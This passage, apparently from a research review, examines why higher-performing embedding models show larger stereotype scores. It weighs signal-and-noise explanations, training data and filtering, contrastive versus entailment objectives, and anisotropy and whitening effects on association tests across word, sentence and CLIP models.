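Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan (2026) give a much larger example in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*. They measured the gender associations of about 100,000 English words and phrases in 12 models, from early word embeddings to current LLMs. In all 12, abstract terms were more male than concrete ones, with an average correlation of −0.17 between maleness and concreteness. This is probably partly because of how websites illustrate ideas. In about 12 million images from Google searches, 67% of the faces were male, and searches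 for abstract terms returned pictures of people more often than searches for concrete terms did. A model can therefore learn to associate abstract ideas with men just because men are overrepresented online. The correlation is weak, but it holds even when words for people are excluded, so gender associations extend well beyond occupations.

### Less noise, closer agreement

To explain Uriot's finding, the argument also needs a reason why agreement with stereotypes should rise with a model's quality. A simple model of signal and noise supplies one. Let $r_i$ be the human rating of occupation $i$, on a scale where the ratings have variance 1, and let $p_i$ be the occupation's position on the gender line:

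$$p_i = b\,r_i + e_i$$

The slope $b$ is the size of the association. The noise $e_i$ is everything else that moves an occupation along the line, such as the word's rarity, its spelling or its other meanings. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and is unrelated to the ratings, the covariance of $p$ and $r$ is $b$, and the variance of $p$ is $b^2 + \sigma^2$. The correlation is therefore

$$\rho = \frac{b}{\sqrt{b^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

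With $b = 1$, cutting the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.5 raises the correlation from 0.71 to 0.89, although the association itself hasn't grown.

The association test behaves in the same way. Suppose half the occupations have a rating of +1 and half a rating of −1, and the noise follows a normal distribution. The group means then differ by $2b$, so with the population standard deviation $d$ is twice the correlation. The share of occupations on the expected side is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $b/\sigma$. These are the values for $b = 1$:

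| Standard deviation of the noise | Correlation with ratings | Effect size d | Share on the expected side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.79 | 98% |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 1.94 | Nearly 100% |

All three scores depend only on the ratio $b/\sigma$. A model with $b = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$ scores 0.71, while a model with half the association ($b = 0.5$) and a quarter of the noise ($\sigma = 0.25$) scores 0.89. We therefore can't tell from Uriot's published scores whether a model's stereotype is stronger or less noisy. The share on the expected side also approaches its maximum early, as do the gender counts of his eight highest-ranked models.

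The derivation assumes that better models have less noise along the gender line in particular. This is plausible because a high MTEB score requires vectors that reflect a text's meaning more than its wording. But training for retrieval also teaches a model finer distinctions, such as between hospital jobs and office jobs, and some of these could move occupations along the gender line for reasons unrelated to the stereotype. To check this assumption, researchers would have to estimate $b$ and $\sigma$ separately for each model.

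### Beliefs that embeddings recover well or badly

If the ratings have a standard deviation of $s$ instead of 1, the correlation becomes $bs/\sqrt{b^2s^2 + \sigma^2}$. When $b$ and $\sigma$ are both 1, the correlation is 0.45 for $s = 0.5$ and 0.89 for $s = 2$. Embeddings should therefore agree best with human beliefs on questions where people see large differences between groups.

Joseph and Morgan (2020) found this in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*. They asked 247 people about 57 identities, such as doctor, toddler and thug, on 17 dimensions that included gender, age, race, goodness, strength and links to institutions such as the family. They then used several measurement methods to try to recover these answers, and those of three older surveys, from 12 public word embeddings. The average correlation was only 0.32. It was much higher for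 gender and institutions than for race, and the choice of dimension mattered more than the choice of embedding or method. The embeddings tended to recover a dimension better when the survey averages on it varied more (a correlation of 0.91).

For individual beliefs, the best set-up for each dimension got 74.9% of the comparisons between identities right. For the most extreme beliefs, it got nearly all of them right. The embeddings correctly ranked "thug" and "criminal" by how likely people thought such a person was to be Black, but they did much worse with "liberal", and Joseph and Morgan could not explain why.

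The 2016 draft's claim that embeddings pick up "the entire spectrum of human biases reflected in language" is therefore too strong. Embeddings reliably contain extreme, widely shared stereotypes, but milder or disputed ones may be indistinguishable from noise. The poor result for race also depends on the list of identities, since few of the 57 differ much in the race that people associate with them. Garg and colleagues had similar trouble with ethnicity. Their bias scores explained 28% of the variation in Hispanic workers' share of occupations but only 6.5% for Asian workers. The same problem may partly explain why Uriot's correlations are lowest for wealth, which he tested with ethnic groups.

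### Two predictions and the evidence from newer models

Two testable predictions follow from this view. As models improve, harmless associations, such as flowers with pleasant words, should become clearer along with social ones, because there is less noise to obscure them. Models too weak to represent gender should also show little gender bias.

Testing the first prediction requires many models, and the table above has only one, GloVe. Researchers have run the flower and weapon tests on 131 CLIP models, which embed images and text in the same space, but there are no comparable results for sentence embedding models. Studies of LLMs give indirect support. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared how 20 people and five LLMs, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 words on ten dimensions of meaning. Larger models agreed more with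 the human ratings, though the improvement varied by dimension. Gender may be one of the dimensions that improve more slowly, since LLMs in *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) matched human ratings of words less closely for gender and dominance than for pleasantness or concreteness. Both studies used ratings that the LLMs gave in written answers, which may differ from the associations in their vectors.

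Uriot's results fit the second prediction on average, since models that separate female from male terms poorly also tend to have low bias scores. Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues (2024), in *Profiling Bias in LLMs*, provide a more independent check with 12 language models. They built a warmth direction and a competence direction from a psychological dictionary, tested whether each could correctly classify other words, and then projected 100 female and 100 male first names onto them. Most of the models placed female names higher on warmth and male names higher on competence, as people do.

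The two exceptions are at opposite ends of the quality range. GPT-Neo-125M, the weakest model, classified only 33% of the competence words correctly. Its directions were better than that score suggests, because 71% of the words were classified correctly when the researchers moved the cut-off to the model's own average. It placed female names higher on both dimensions, so it still had a significant gender bias, but not the usual stereotype. OLMo-1B had the highest accuracy on warmth and tied for the highest on competence, yet its competence gap between male and female names was not significant. So a model can represent competence well without a clear stereotype about who has it, at least on this test. Sentence-t5-xl and nomic-embed-text-v1 are similar exceptions in Uriot's sample. At most, then, better learning makes stereotypes more likely.

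### Accuracy, harm and benchmark scores

An association can be statistically accurate and still do harm when software applies it to a person. Caliskan and colleagues allow for this by using "bias" for any prior information, "stereotyped" for biases from parts of culture that are known to lead to harmful behaviour, and "prejudiced" for actions based on such biases. In an example from Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, someone who studies old job advertisements to find out whether men or women did the work needs the link between occupations and gender. Using the same link to judge a job applicant is unfair, because the share of women among nurses does not show whether a particular man is a good nurse.

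In a field experiment, résumés with European American names received 50% more interview offers than otherwise identical résumés with African American names. In GloVe, the European American names from that experiment are closer to pleasant words than the African American names are, with an effect size of 1.50 or 1.28 depending on the word list. Caliskan and colleagues recommend setting explicit rules for acceptable behaviour, and the 2016 draft is sceptical of changing the vectors. That advice suits a system that makes its decision in a separate step. It is harder to follow in a search engine that ranks documents by cosine similarity, because the association affects the ranking directly unless the developer adds a correction.

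The argument also doesn't show that stereotypes improve benchmark scores. A model may need the link between "nurse" and "she" to do well, or it may learn the link only because nothing in training discourages it. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) supports the first possibility. The researchers found that different aspects of meaning share directions in the vector space. They projected 301 words onto 28 scales, such as kind to cruel, in the embedding tables of Google's Gemma 3 models, and the words' positions correlated with people's ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7. The scales overlapped much as they do in human judgements. When the researchers moved the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful", the model also rated winter as kinder. Making the directions independent lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%.

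That loss suggests that the overlap carries meaning, so removing one association may damage others. But the loss was measured by agreement with human ratings, which contain stereotypes themselves, and the transformation changed every direction at once. The experiment therefore can't show what a model would lose if only its stereotypes were removed. Attempts to remove the stereotype from "nurse" while keeping the gender in "aunt" test this more directly.

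Even if the argument is right, better models don't have to be more biased. *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect* (2022) argues that better embeddings should measure the social bias in their training text more accurately. In the signal-and-noise model, the text determines $b$ and quality reduces $\sigma$. A better model trained on less stereotyped text would then have smaller associations than a worse model trained on more stereotyped text, and could have a lower bias score.

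## The view that training data and objectives set the level of bias

Benchmark performance and bias may rise together only because of how developers pursue high scores. Some ways of selecting and filtering training data, and some training objectives, may both raise scores and strengthen stereotypes. The highest-ranked models would then be more biased on average, but a developer who chose different data or a different objective could get a high score with less bias.

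### How one choice can raise both

Suppose half of a group of models use a certain data filter. Let $F$ be 1 for these models and 0 for the others, and let performance $Q$ and bias $B$ be

$$Q = qF + u, \qquad B = bF + v$$

where $u$ and $v$ are random differences between models, unrelated to the filter and to each other. The covariance of performance and bias is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Q, B) = qb\,\mathrm{Var}(F)$$

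which is positive whenever the filter raises both. For example, let the filter add 5 benchmark points and 0.2 to the bias score, and let the random differences have standard deviations of 2 points and 0.1. The correlation is 0.55, although it is zero among the models with the filter and zero among those without it. A choice that raises performance but lowers bias has a negative $b$ and produces a negative correlation.

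Uriot's 13 scored models differ in too many ways at once to show whether something like this happened. People who think that models learn stereotypes along with meaning can also accept that the training text matters. The two sides disagree about how much usable training datasets differ in the stereotypes they contain, and whether developers can reduce those stereotypes without losing performance.

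### Training data in 131 image-text models

The largest study of these questions, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025), tested 131 CLIP models, which have one encoder for text and one for images. Contrastive training on captioned images brings a photo's vector close to its caption's vector, so the association test works on both images and text. The models had 102 million to 5 billion parameters and covered 55 architectures and 26 training datasets.

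Every test measures whether a model places one group closer to pleasant things than another. The pairs are flowers and insects, musical instruments and weapons, European Americans and African Americans, women and men, and young and old people. For the attributes, the researchers took the 25 most pleasant and 25 most unpleasant words from a list that people had rated and put them into neutral templates like SEAT's. They chose 50 rated photos in the same way. Text and images can each serve as targets or attributes, which gives 26 tests and 3,406 effect sizes.

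About 79% of the effect sizes have the expected sign. The average $d$ is 1.34 for flowers and insects and 1.49 for instruments and weapons, but only 0.36 for gender, 0.25 for race and 0.01 for age. A mixed-effects regression then relates $d$ to the features of the models:

$$d_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(\text{parameters})_{ij} + \beta_2\,\text{architecture}_{ij} + \beta_3\,\text{dataset}_{ij} + \beta_4 \log(\text{dataset size})_{ij} + u_{0j} + u_{1j}\log(\text{parameters})_{ij} + u_{2j}\log(\text{dataset size})_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

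Here $i$ is a single result and $j$ is a kind of test, such as a text-only test of gender. The $u$ terms give each kind of test its own baseline and its own response to model size and dataset size, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. The coefficient $\beta_3$ is the average difference in $d$ between models trained on one family of datasets and models trained on CC12M, a set of 12 million captioned images. Ghate and colleagues chose CC12M as the reference because they expected it to produce the least bias.

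| Factor | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DFN data | 0.608 | 0.380 to 0.835 |
| CommonPool data | 0.399 | 0.191 to 0.608 |
| Merged-2B data | 0.396 | 0.145 to 0.646 |
| WebLI data | 0.387 | 0.149 to 0.625 |
| DataComp data | 0.360 | 0.149 to 0.571 |
| OpenAI's data | 0.351 | 0.161 to 0.541 |
| LAION data | 0.333 | 0.125 to 0.541 |
| MetaCLIP data | 0.314 | 0.096 to 0.532 |
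| YFCC15M data | 0.233 | 0.025 to 0.441 |
| Dataset size (logarithm) | 0.062 | 0.004 to 0.121 |
| Number of parameters (logarithm) | 0.010 | −0.025 to 0.045 |

All dataset families except YFCC15M differ significantly from CC12M at the study's strict threshold of 0.01. Architecture family, number of parameters and dataset size have no significant effect at that threshold. Dataset size has a p-value of 0.037, so at the more usual threshold of 0.05, larger datasets are associated with slightly higher $d$. This effect is small compared with the difference between DFN and CC12M.

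The regression coefficients are weaker evidence of social bias than they appear. Eight of the 26 tests are about flowers, insects, instruments and weapons, and the regression pools them with the social tests, so some of DFN's 0.608 could come from a clearer distinction between flowers and insects. The baseline, CC12M, is also unusual because its creators replaced people's names in the captions with a placeholder. Eight of the tests use names to represent race, age or gender, and a model that saw few names in training is unlikely to have learned strong associations with them. This may be partly why all the other datasets look more biased than CC12M.

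### Performance and the sign of the gender result

The regression doesn't include performance, so Ghate and colleagues correlated $d$ separately with the models' scores on VTAB+, a set of 35 image classification and retrieval tasks. These are the results for the tests that use only text, which are the closest to tests of a sentence embedding model:

| Text-only test | Correlation of d with performance |
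|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 0.59 |
| Instruments and weapons | 0.71 |
| Women and men | −0.27 |

For race and age, most of the correlations were not significant, with or without images. The one clear exception was a correlation of 0.35 for race in the image-only test.

The negative gender result is easy to misread because a positive $d$ in this test means that the model places women closer to pleasant words than it places men. The researchers treat this as the stereotyped direction because earlier studies had found it in word embeddings. The training data may explain this association. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in a dataset used to train many CLIP models and measured the sentiment of the captions. Among non-neutral captions, 21% of those for images of women were negative, compared with 33% of those for images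 of men.

The correlation of −0.27 means that better models tend to favour women less in this respect. Ghate and colleagues describe this as a growing positive association with men. But lowering a positive $d$ brings a model closer to treating the two groups equally, so the better models could be less biased. None of the tests involves occupations, so the result doesn't show whether better models place "nurse" closer to "she".

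If stereotypes came with meaning, both harmless and social associations should become clearer as models improve. Only the harmless ones do, with performance accounting for about half of the variation in the instrument test (0.71² = 0.50). A defender of the meaning-based view could reply that the average effects for race and age are small, and that a better model can't sharpen an association that its training data barely contain. This is reasonable, but it implies that the data determine which stereotypes a model learns. VTAB+ is also a poor measure of how well a model understands text, since it tests image recognition, including on medical photographs.

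### Filtering as a common cause

DFN (Data Filtering Networks) is the dataset family with the highest coefficient. Its developers trained neural networks to pick good image-caption pairs from CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion pairs from the web. A CLIP model trained on the selected pairs correctly classified 84.4% of the images in ImageNet, a standard test, without training on ImageNet, and outperformed models trained on DataComp and LAION data. The same filter may therefore have raised both performance and bias.

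*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examines how an older filter of this kind changes the data. The filter uses OpenAI's CLIP to calculate the cosine similarity between each image and its caption, then keeps the top 30% of pairs. It kept 3.84 million of the 12.8 million pairs in the study's sample. The best baseline method for building DataComp included this step, so it does help performance.

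Commercial software labeled about 11,000 images that contained a single face. The sample had 42.1% more images of men than of women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. A caption with "technology" or "career" was also more likely to pass the filter if it mentioned a man than a woman, while the opposite was true for "queen" and "girl". This makes sense because the filter relies on cosine similarities. If CLIP associates careers with men, an image of a man fits a caption about a career slightly better, and the pair is more likely to pass.

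Hong and colleagues didn't train models on the data before and after filtering, so their audit shows a plausible mechanism but doesn't measure its effect on a model. The regression coefficients only partly support this mechanism. DFN's coefficient is higher than CommonPool's, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. DataComp, another filtered selection from CommonPool, has a slightly lower coefficient than CommonPool, perhaps because the CommonPool family also includes filtered versions.

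The effect of filtering on bias also fits the idea that a model that learns better also learns stereotypes better. Keeping only captions that match their images makes the training data less noisy, so a model can learn every association in it more clearly. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to estimate a filter's effect on harmless and social associations separately. A filter that only reduces noise should strengthen both, while one that selects stereotyped pairs should strengthen the social associations in particular.

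Girrbach and colleagues give more direct evidence that the data matter. For each of 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor", they calculated the share of women in images whose captions contain the word. They then compared this share with how much closer a CLIP model places the word to images of women than to images of men. A linear fit explained 57% to 71% of the variation, depending on the test images, with similar results for 12 CLIP models. This explains why a model associates some words with women more strongly than other words, but not why some models are more biased than others, because the models learned from the same data.

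### Encoder size, corpus size and corpus source

A comparison of models that differ in only one respect would be better evidence. In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) compared six published CLIP models that share a contrastive objective. OpenAI trained two of them on 400 million image-caption pairs that it hasn't released. The open-source project OpenCLIP trained the other four, two on 400 million pairs from LAION and two on 2 billion. Each of the three datasets was used to train one model with a small encoder and one with a large encoder.

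The models assigned labels to FairFace portraits, which show only faces, and to PATA photos, which include the surroundings. The labels were about crime, communion (traits such as warmth) and agency (traits such as assertiveness). The measure, skew, is the relative gap between groups. If a model assigns a criminal label to 12% of one group and 8% of another, the skew is (12 − 8)/8 = 0.5.

According to the paper's abstract, LAION data improve gender fairness but increase racial skew compared with OpenAI's data, yet the results section describes the LAION models as more gender-biased. Two summary tables also show the same rows for different models. The averages below therefore use the separate results for each model and weight crime, communion and agency equally. Lower values mean smaller gaps.

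| Training data | Encoder | Gender, FairFace | Gender, PATA | Race, FairFace | Race, PATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million | Small | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 1.31 |
| OpenAI, 400 million | Large | 0.19 | 0.14 | 1.90 | 0.68 |
| LAION, 400 million | Small | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| LAION, 400 million | Large | 1.12 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.87 |
| LAION, 2 billion | Small | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
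| LAION, 2 billion | Large | 1.21 | 0.57 | 1.53 | 1.66 |

The data source most clearly affects gender skew in the large encoders, where the skew is six to eight times as large with 400 million LAION pairs as with OpenAI's data. Contrary to the abstract, racial skew is lower with LAION in three of four comparisons at equal size. A larger encoder reduces gender skew with OpenAI's data but increases it with 400 million LAION pairs. Adding more LAION data has no consistent effect on gender skew but increases racial skew in three of four comparisons.

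These results suggest that the effect of model size depends on the training data, which would explain why Ghate and colleagues found no general effect of size. But there is only one model for each combination, and the crime labels dominate the averages. The models gave these labels to between 3% and 13% of the FairFace portraits, so a few images can change the relative gap considerably. Al Sahili and colleagues write that the most accurate model, the large encoder trained on 2 billion LAION pairs, has the largest racial skew. This is true on PATA, but OpenAI's large encoder has a larger skew on FairFace.

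### Training on different data

Published models usually differ in more than their data. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 CLIP models themselves, on original and balanced data. Their balancing algorithm drops about 10% of the image-caption pairs so men and women appear equally often and gender no longer correlates with occupation. Comparing the resulting models directly tests whether changing the data can break the link between performance and bias.

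With lightly filtered data, balancing reduced the models' gender bias about occupations. It also made them better at classifying images but worse at retrieval. The researchers attribute both changes to the balanced data showing fewer people, since few images in the classification tests show people but more than 40% of those in a main retrieval test do. Longer training on the original data increased the bias, as would be expected if models that learn their data more thoroughly also absorb more of its stereotypes.

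The researchers then trained a newer type of model, SigLIP, on quality-filtered data. To measure bias, they showed it one image of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. The table shows some of the performance scores and the largest difference, in percentage points, between the probabilities of choosing the man and the woman for any occupation.

| Measure | Original data | Balanced data |
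|---|---|---|
| Gender gap on FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Gender gap on UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Gender gap on MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| ImageNet accuracy without further training | 77.0 | 77.5 |
| Finding captions for COCO images | 86.0 | 87.1 |
| Finding COCO images for captions | 73.4 | 73.7 |

The gap shrank by 12% to 28%, and all the performance scores rose slightly. This is the best evidence that developers can lower bias and keep performance by changing the data, at least in image-text models. But most of the gap remained, and the performance gains are so small that they could be due to chance, since the study reports only one result for each version.

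The evidence that data matters is weaker for language models. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared 25 one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text and found largely similar bias profiles. The bias score is the share of sentence pairs for which a model prefers the stereotyped version, so 50% is neutral. On one bias test, keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest raised the score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 points for another. Both changes may be noise, because ten smaller models that differed only in random seed varied by 3.9 points on the same test.

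Bias also appeared early in training, around the time the models learned basic language skills. In OLMo 2 1B, the steep rise ended after about 7% of pretraining. Yahia and colleagues attribute this to word co-occurrence, which teaches a model both language and stereotypes. If most large collections of English web text contain similar stereotypes, choosing between them won't change bias much. Deliberately balancing the data, as in *CLIP the Bias*, changes the relevant associations more.

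Later training can also raise performance and bias together. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) tested an Olmo 3 model on hiring decisions after successive stages of training. Training on example answers increased the model's sensitivity to applicants' qualifications more than any other stage, and also led to a significant increase in age bias. This evidence comes from only one model.

### Similarity and entailment as training objectives

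In *Logic Against Bias*, Luo and Glass (2023) tested whether training for similarity causes stereotyped associations. They compared sentence embedding models with classifiers trained on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence probably follows from another. "The person is a nurse" and "The person is a woman" may be similar in a biased vector space, but neither follows from the other.

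The similarity models were versions of SimCSE, which fine-tunes a language model with a contrastive objective. The unsupervised version learns from plain sentences, while the supervised one also uses pairs from entailment datasets. The entailment classifiers learned from MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled "entailed", "neutral" or "contradictory". Luo and Glass also tested the original language models, including BERT and its successor RoBERTa.

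One test asked the models to link 65 occupations to male or female terms such as "uncle" and "aunt". A fairness score of 100 means a model linked the occupations equally often to both genders, and 0 means it linked them only to one. Because a model that chooses at random would also look fair, another test measured whether the models recognized "aunt" as feminine and "uncle" as masculine. For the classifiers, the researchers used either the continuous entailment score or only the predicted label.

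| Model | Gender recognition (%), BERT | Occupation fairness, BERT | Gender recognition (%), RoBERTa | Occupation fairness, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 64.1 | 91.3 | 57.0 | 72.7 |
| Unsupervised SimCSE | 85.9 | 68.8 | 88.0 | 55.9 |
| Supervised SimCSE | 97.2 | 30.5 | 99.3 | 42.9 |
| Entailment classifier, score | 100.0 | 68.6 | 99.3 | 87.5 |
| Entailment classifier, label | 75.0 | 98.4 | 88.7 | 95.8 |

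In the first three rows, the models that recognize gender better are also less fair about occupations. Luo and Glass note that "stronger sentence encoders can lead to more biased reasoning results". This pattern resembles Uriot's finding and alone would support the idea that stereotypes come with meaning. But the RoBERTa entailment classifier recognizes gender as well as supervised SimCSE does and has about twice its fairness score, so a model can evidently recognize that an aunt is a woman without strongly linking women to certain occupations.

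A test with StereoSet, which contains stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and unrelated sentences, gave a similar result. With RoBERTa, supervised SimCSE ranked a related sentence above an unrelated one in 95.1% of cases and had a fairness score of 80.3, compared with 96.1% and 92.2 for the entailment classifier's continuous score. But the BERT classifier's continuous score was no fairer about occupations than unsupervised SimCSE.

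An important limitation of the comparison is that an entailment classifier reads two texts together and predicts their relation, whereas a sentence embedding model computes a vector for each text separately. A search engine can store these vectors in advance, but it would have to run the classifier for every pair of query and document. When Luo and Glass plotted the classifier's internal vectors, related occupations did not form the clear groups they had formed in SimCSE. The classifier may be fairer partly because it has lost the information about similarity that makes embeddings useful.

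The predicted labels also make the classifier look fairer than its continuous scores do. If it labels both "uncle" and "aunt" as neutral for an occupation, the labels don't show a small preference for one of them. An embedding model can't avoid stereotypes this way, because cosine similarity ranks one text above another unless their values are exactly equal.

### Stereotypes in the inference data

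The entailment data contain stereotypes. In *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017) examined SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs that many developers have used to train sentence encoders, including supervised SimCSE. Crowdworkers read the caption of a photo and wrote a new caption that was definitely true, possibly true, or definitely false. They couldn't see the photo, so they often had to guess what the people in it were like.

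The researchers measured which words in the new captions went with which words in the original ones. Their measure, pointwise mutual information, compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w_1, w_2) = \log \frac{P(w_1, w_2)}{P(w_1)\,P(w_2)}$$

If a word appears in 1% of the new captions overall but in 4% of those written in response to original captions about women, its PMI with "women" is log 4, about 1.39. Because $w_1$ comes from the original caption and $w_2$ from the new one, the measure captures what the crowdworkers added.

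Gender stereotypes were the clearest. "Hairdresser" was among the words most strongly associated with "woman", as were "gossip" and "husbands" with "women". In captions that were definitely true, "men" was associated with "workers" and "computers". Stereotypes about race and ethnicity were weaker in the word counts, although words about food were prominent for "Asian", and some individual captions were openly racist. Rudinger and colleagues warn that other stereotypes may have been too rare to detect.

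The effect of these pairs depends on the objective. Supervised SimCSE moves the vectors of a caption and an entailed caption closer together and pushes contradictory captions away. If the entailed captions for men often mention computers, training also moves the vectors for men and computers closer together. Supervised SimCSE had the lowest occupation fairness in Luo and Glass's comparison with both BERT and RoBERTa. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because they didn't retrain the model without the stereotyped pairs.

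The stereotypes seemed especially strong in the captions labeled "neutral", which are those that might be true. These pairs could even be useful for training an entailment classifier. A neutral pair that links a woman to hairdressing trains the classifier not to infer the occupation from her gender. Supervised SimCSE leaves out neutral pairs, so it doesn't get this training. The same kind of sentence pair may therefore strengthen a stereotype under one objective and weaken it under another, so the data and the objective can't be judged separately.

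No comparable experiment has trained current sentence embedding models on several datasets and objectives and then measured both their MTEB scores and their bias. Yadav's comparison of fine-tuning methods comes closest, but her result depended on how she measured bias. The argument that data and objectives cause Uriot's correlation therefore relies mainly on evidence from image-text models and entailment classifiers.

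## The view that bias scores of different models are not comparable

Both explanations so far assume that the higher-ranked models in Uriot's sample really are more biased. But a bias score depends on the geometry of a model's vector space as well as on the stereotypes in it. If a model represents gender poorly, or if its vectors all point in much the same direction, an association test can give it a low score for reasons unrelated to fairness. Part of the correlation between rank and bias score would then only show that the tests work better on better models.

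### Newer encoders that looked less biased

The problem came up as soon as researchers applied the association test to sentences. In 2019 May and colleagues ran SEAT on seven encoders. Four were simple or older designs, including averaged GloVe vectors, and three (ELMo, GPT and BERT) were new language models. These are some of the effect sizes for sentences:

| Test | GloVe average | InferSent | GenSen | Universal Sentence Encoder | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
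|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.22 | 1.38 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| European and African American names, pleasantness | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 0.32 | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Male and female names, career and family | 1.74 | 1.69 | 1.63 | 0.83 | −0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

May and colleagues warned against taking BERT's test results at face value and concluding that it has almost none of the stereotypes that GloVe has. BERT had learned from ordinary text, and its developers had done nothing to control bias, so there was no reason to expect the stereotypes to be missing. A significant result is good evidence of an association, but a result near zero can mean either that there is no association or that the test isn't sensitive enough to detect one in that model.

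Some results made the second possibility more likely. One test measures whether a model associates mathematics with men and the arts with women, and another replaces mathematics with science. The two should give similar results, but BERT's p-values were 0.00001 and 0.14. For ELMo, the p-values of three tests of racial bias fell from 1 to 0.0001 as the word lists got shorter, although shorter lists should give weaker evidence. May and colleagues suspected the templates and also cosine similarity, which may be a poor measure for these encoders.

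The harmless associations also support this view. When the test used single words, BERT's effect size for flowers and insects was only 0.22, compared with 1.50 for GloVe. Since that low score isn't evidence that BERT is impartial between flowers and insects, its low score for racial bias isn't evidence of impartiality either.

BERT is newer than GloVe, but without contrastive training it is a worse sentence embedding model, scoring 38.3 on MTEB against GloVe's 42.0. The 2019 results therefore fit Uriot's correlation, because BERT also had lower bias scores, and they also suggest a different cause for the correlation.

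### What a shared direction does to cosines

Researchers call the tendency of a model's vectors to point in a common direction anisotropy. A simple example shows how it changes a bias score. Take vectors of length 1 and add to each the same extra component, at right angles to all of them and of length $k$. Every dot product grows by $k^2$ and every length becomes $\sqrt{1+k^2}$, so the new cosine is

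$$\cos'(x, y) = \frac{\cos(x, y) + k^2}{1 + k^2}$$

With $k = 2$, a cosine of 0.6 becomes 4.6/5 = 0.92 and a cosine of 0.2 becomes 4.2/5 = 0.84. If these are the cosines of "nurse" with the female and male terms, the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.08, although the model has learned the same relationships.

This distortion is easy to undo. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) estimates a baseline $\mu$ for each model, the average cosine between unrelated questions, which is above 0.90 in several models of the Qwen family. The correction subtracts $\mu$ from each cosine and divides the result by $1 - \mu$. In the example, texts with an original cosine of 0 now have a cosine of 0.8, so $\mu$ is 0.8 and the correction turns 0.92 and 0.84 back into 0.6 and 0.2.

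Neither of Uriot's scores depends on scale, so they don't need this correction, at least for a uniform shift. Simple anisotropy therefore can't explain why lower-ranked models had lower scores.

Real embedding spaces are less regular. Suppose "pilot" starts with cosines of 0.2 to the female terms and 0.6 to the male terms, and "nurse" starts with the opposite. Then a shared component is added, with length 2 for the occupations and the female terms but length 1 for the male terms. "Pilot" now has cosines of 0.84 to the female terms and 0.82 to the male terms, and "nurse" has cosines of 0.92 and 0.70. Both jobs are now closer to the female terms, so the share on the expected side drops from 100% to 50%, even though "nurse" still clearly leans more female than "pilot".

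Word frequency can cause this kind of shift. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that, under idealized conditions, a gender-neutral word in a word2vec or GloVe embedding is equally close to two attribute words only if both occur equally often in the training text. "Man" and "woman" roughly meet this condition, but other pairs may not.

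### Correcting the space before the test

Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, measured how much such distortions matter in practice. They compared seven models on the ten tests of Caliskan and colleagues, before and after whitening the vectors:

$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of a large sample of the model's vectors and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. Subtracting the average removes the shared component. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ compresses the directions in which the vectors vary a lot and stretches those in which they vary little. Before whitening, the average cosine between random vectors was 0.06 for word2vec, 0.19 for GloVe, 0.82 for BERT and 0.997 for GPT-2. It was 0.39 and 0.48 for two SimCSE models, which are trained contrastively. After whitening, the average cosine was close to zero for all seven models.

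After whitening, 12 of the 70 results lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. GPT-2's score on the test of musical instruments and weapons went from −0.87, which would mean that weapons are more pleasant, to 1.05, which is in the expected direction. The correlation of its cosines with human similarity ratings for word pairs rose from 0.26 to 0.62, so whitening clearly improved them. Most of the tests that lost significance were about race, such as one in GloVe that fell from 0.95 to 0.24. Raw scores can thus be too high or too low, so they don't give an upper or lower limit.

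For contrastive models, which are closest to the ones Uriot tested, whitening also changed 7 of 20 results. In the SimCSE version of BERT, the score for mathematics, the arts and gender rose from 0.47 to 1.18. It is less clear that the new scores are better. Whitening lowered both models' agreement with human ratings of sentence similarity, in one case from 0.84 to 0.79. In the SimCSE version of RoBERTa, the effect size for instruments and weapons fell from 1.47 to 0.15. Ono and colleagues attribute the lack of this association in raw GPT-2 vectors to distortion, and by the same standard whitening distorted the SimCSE vectors. They recommend reporting raw and whitened scores together.

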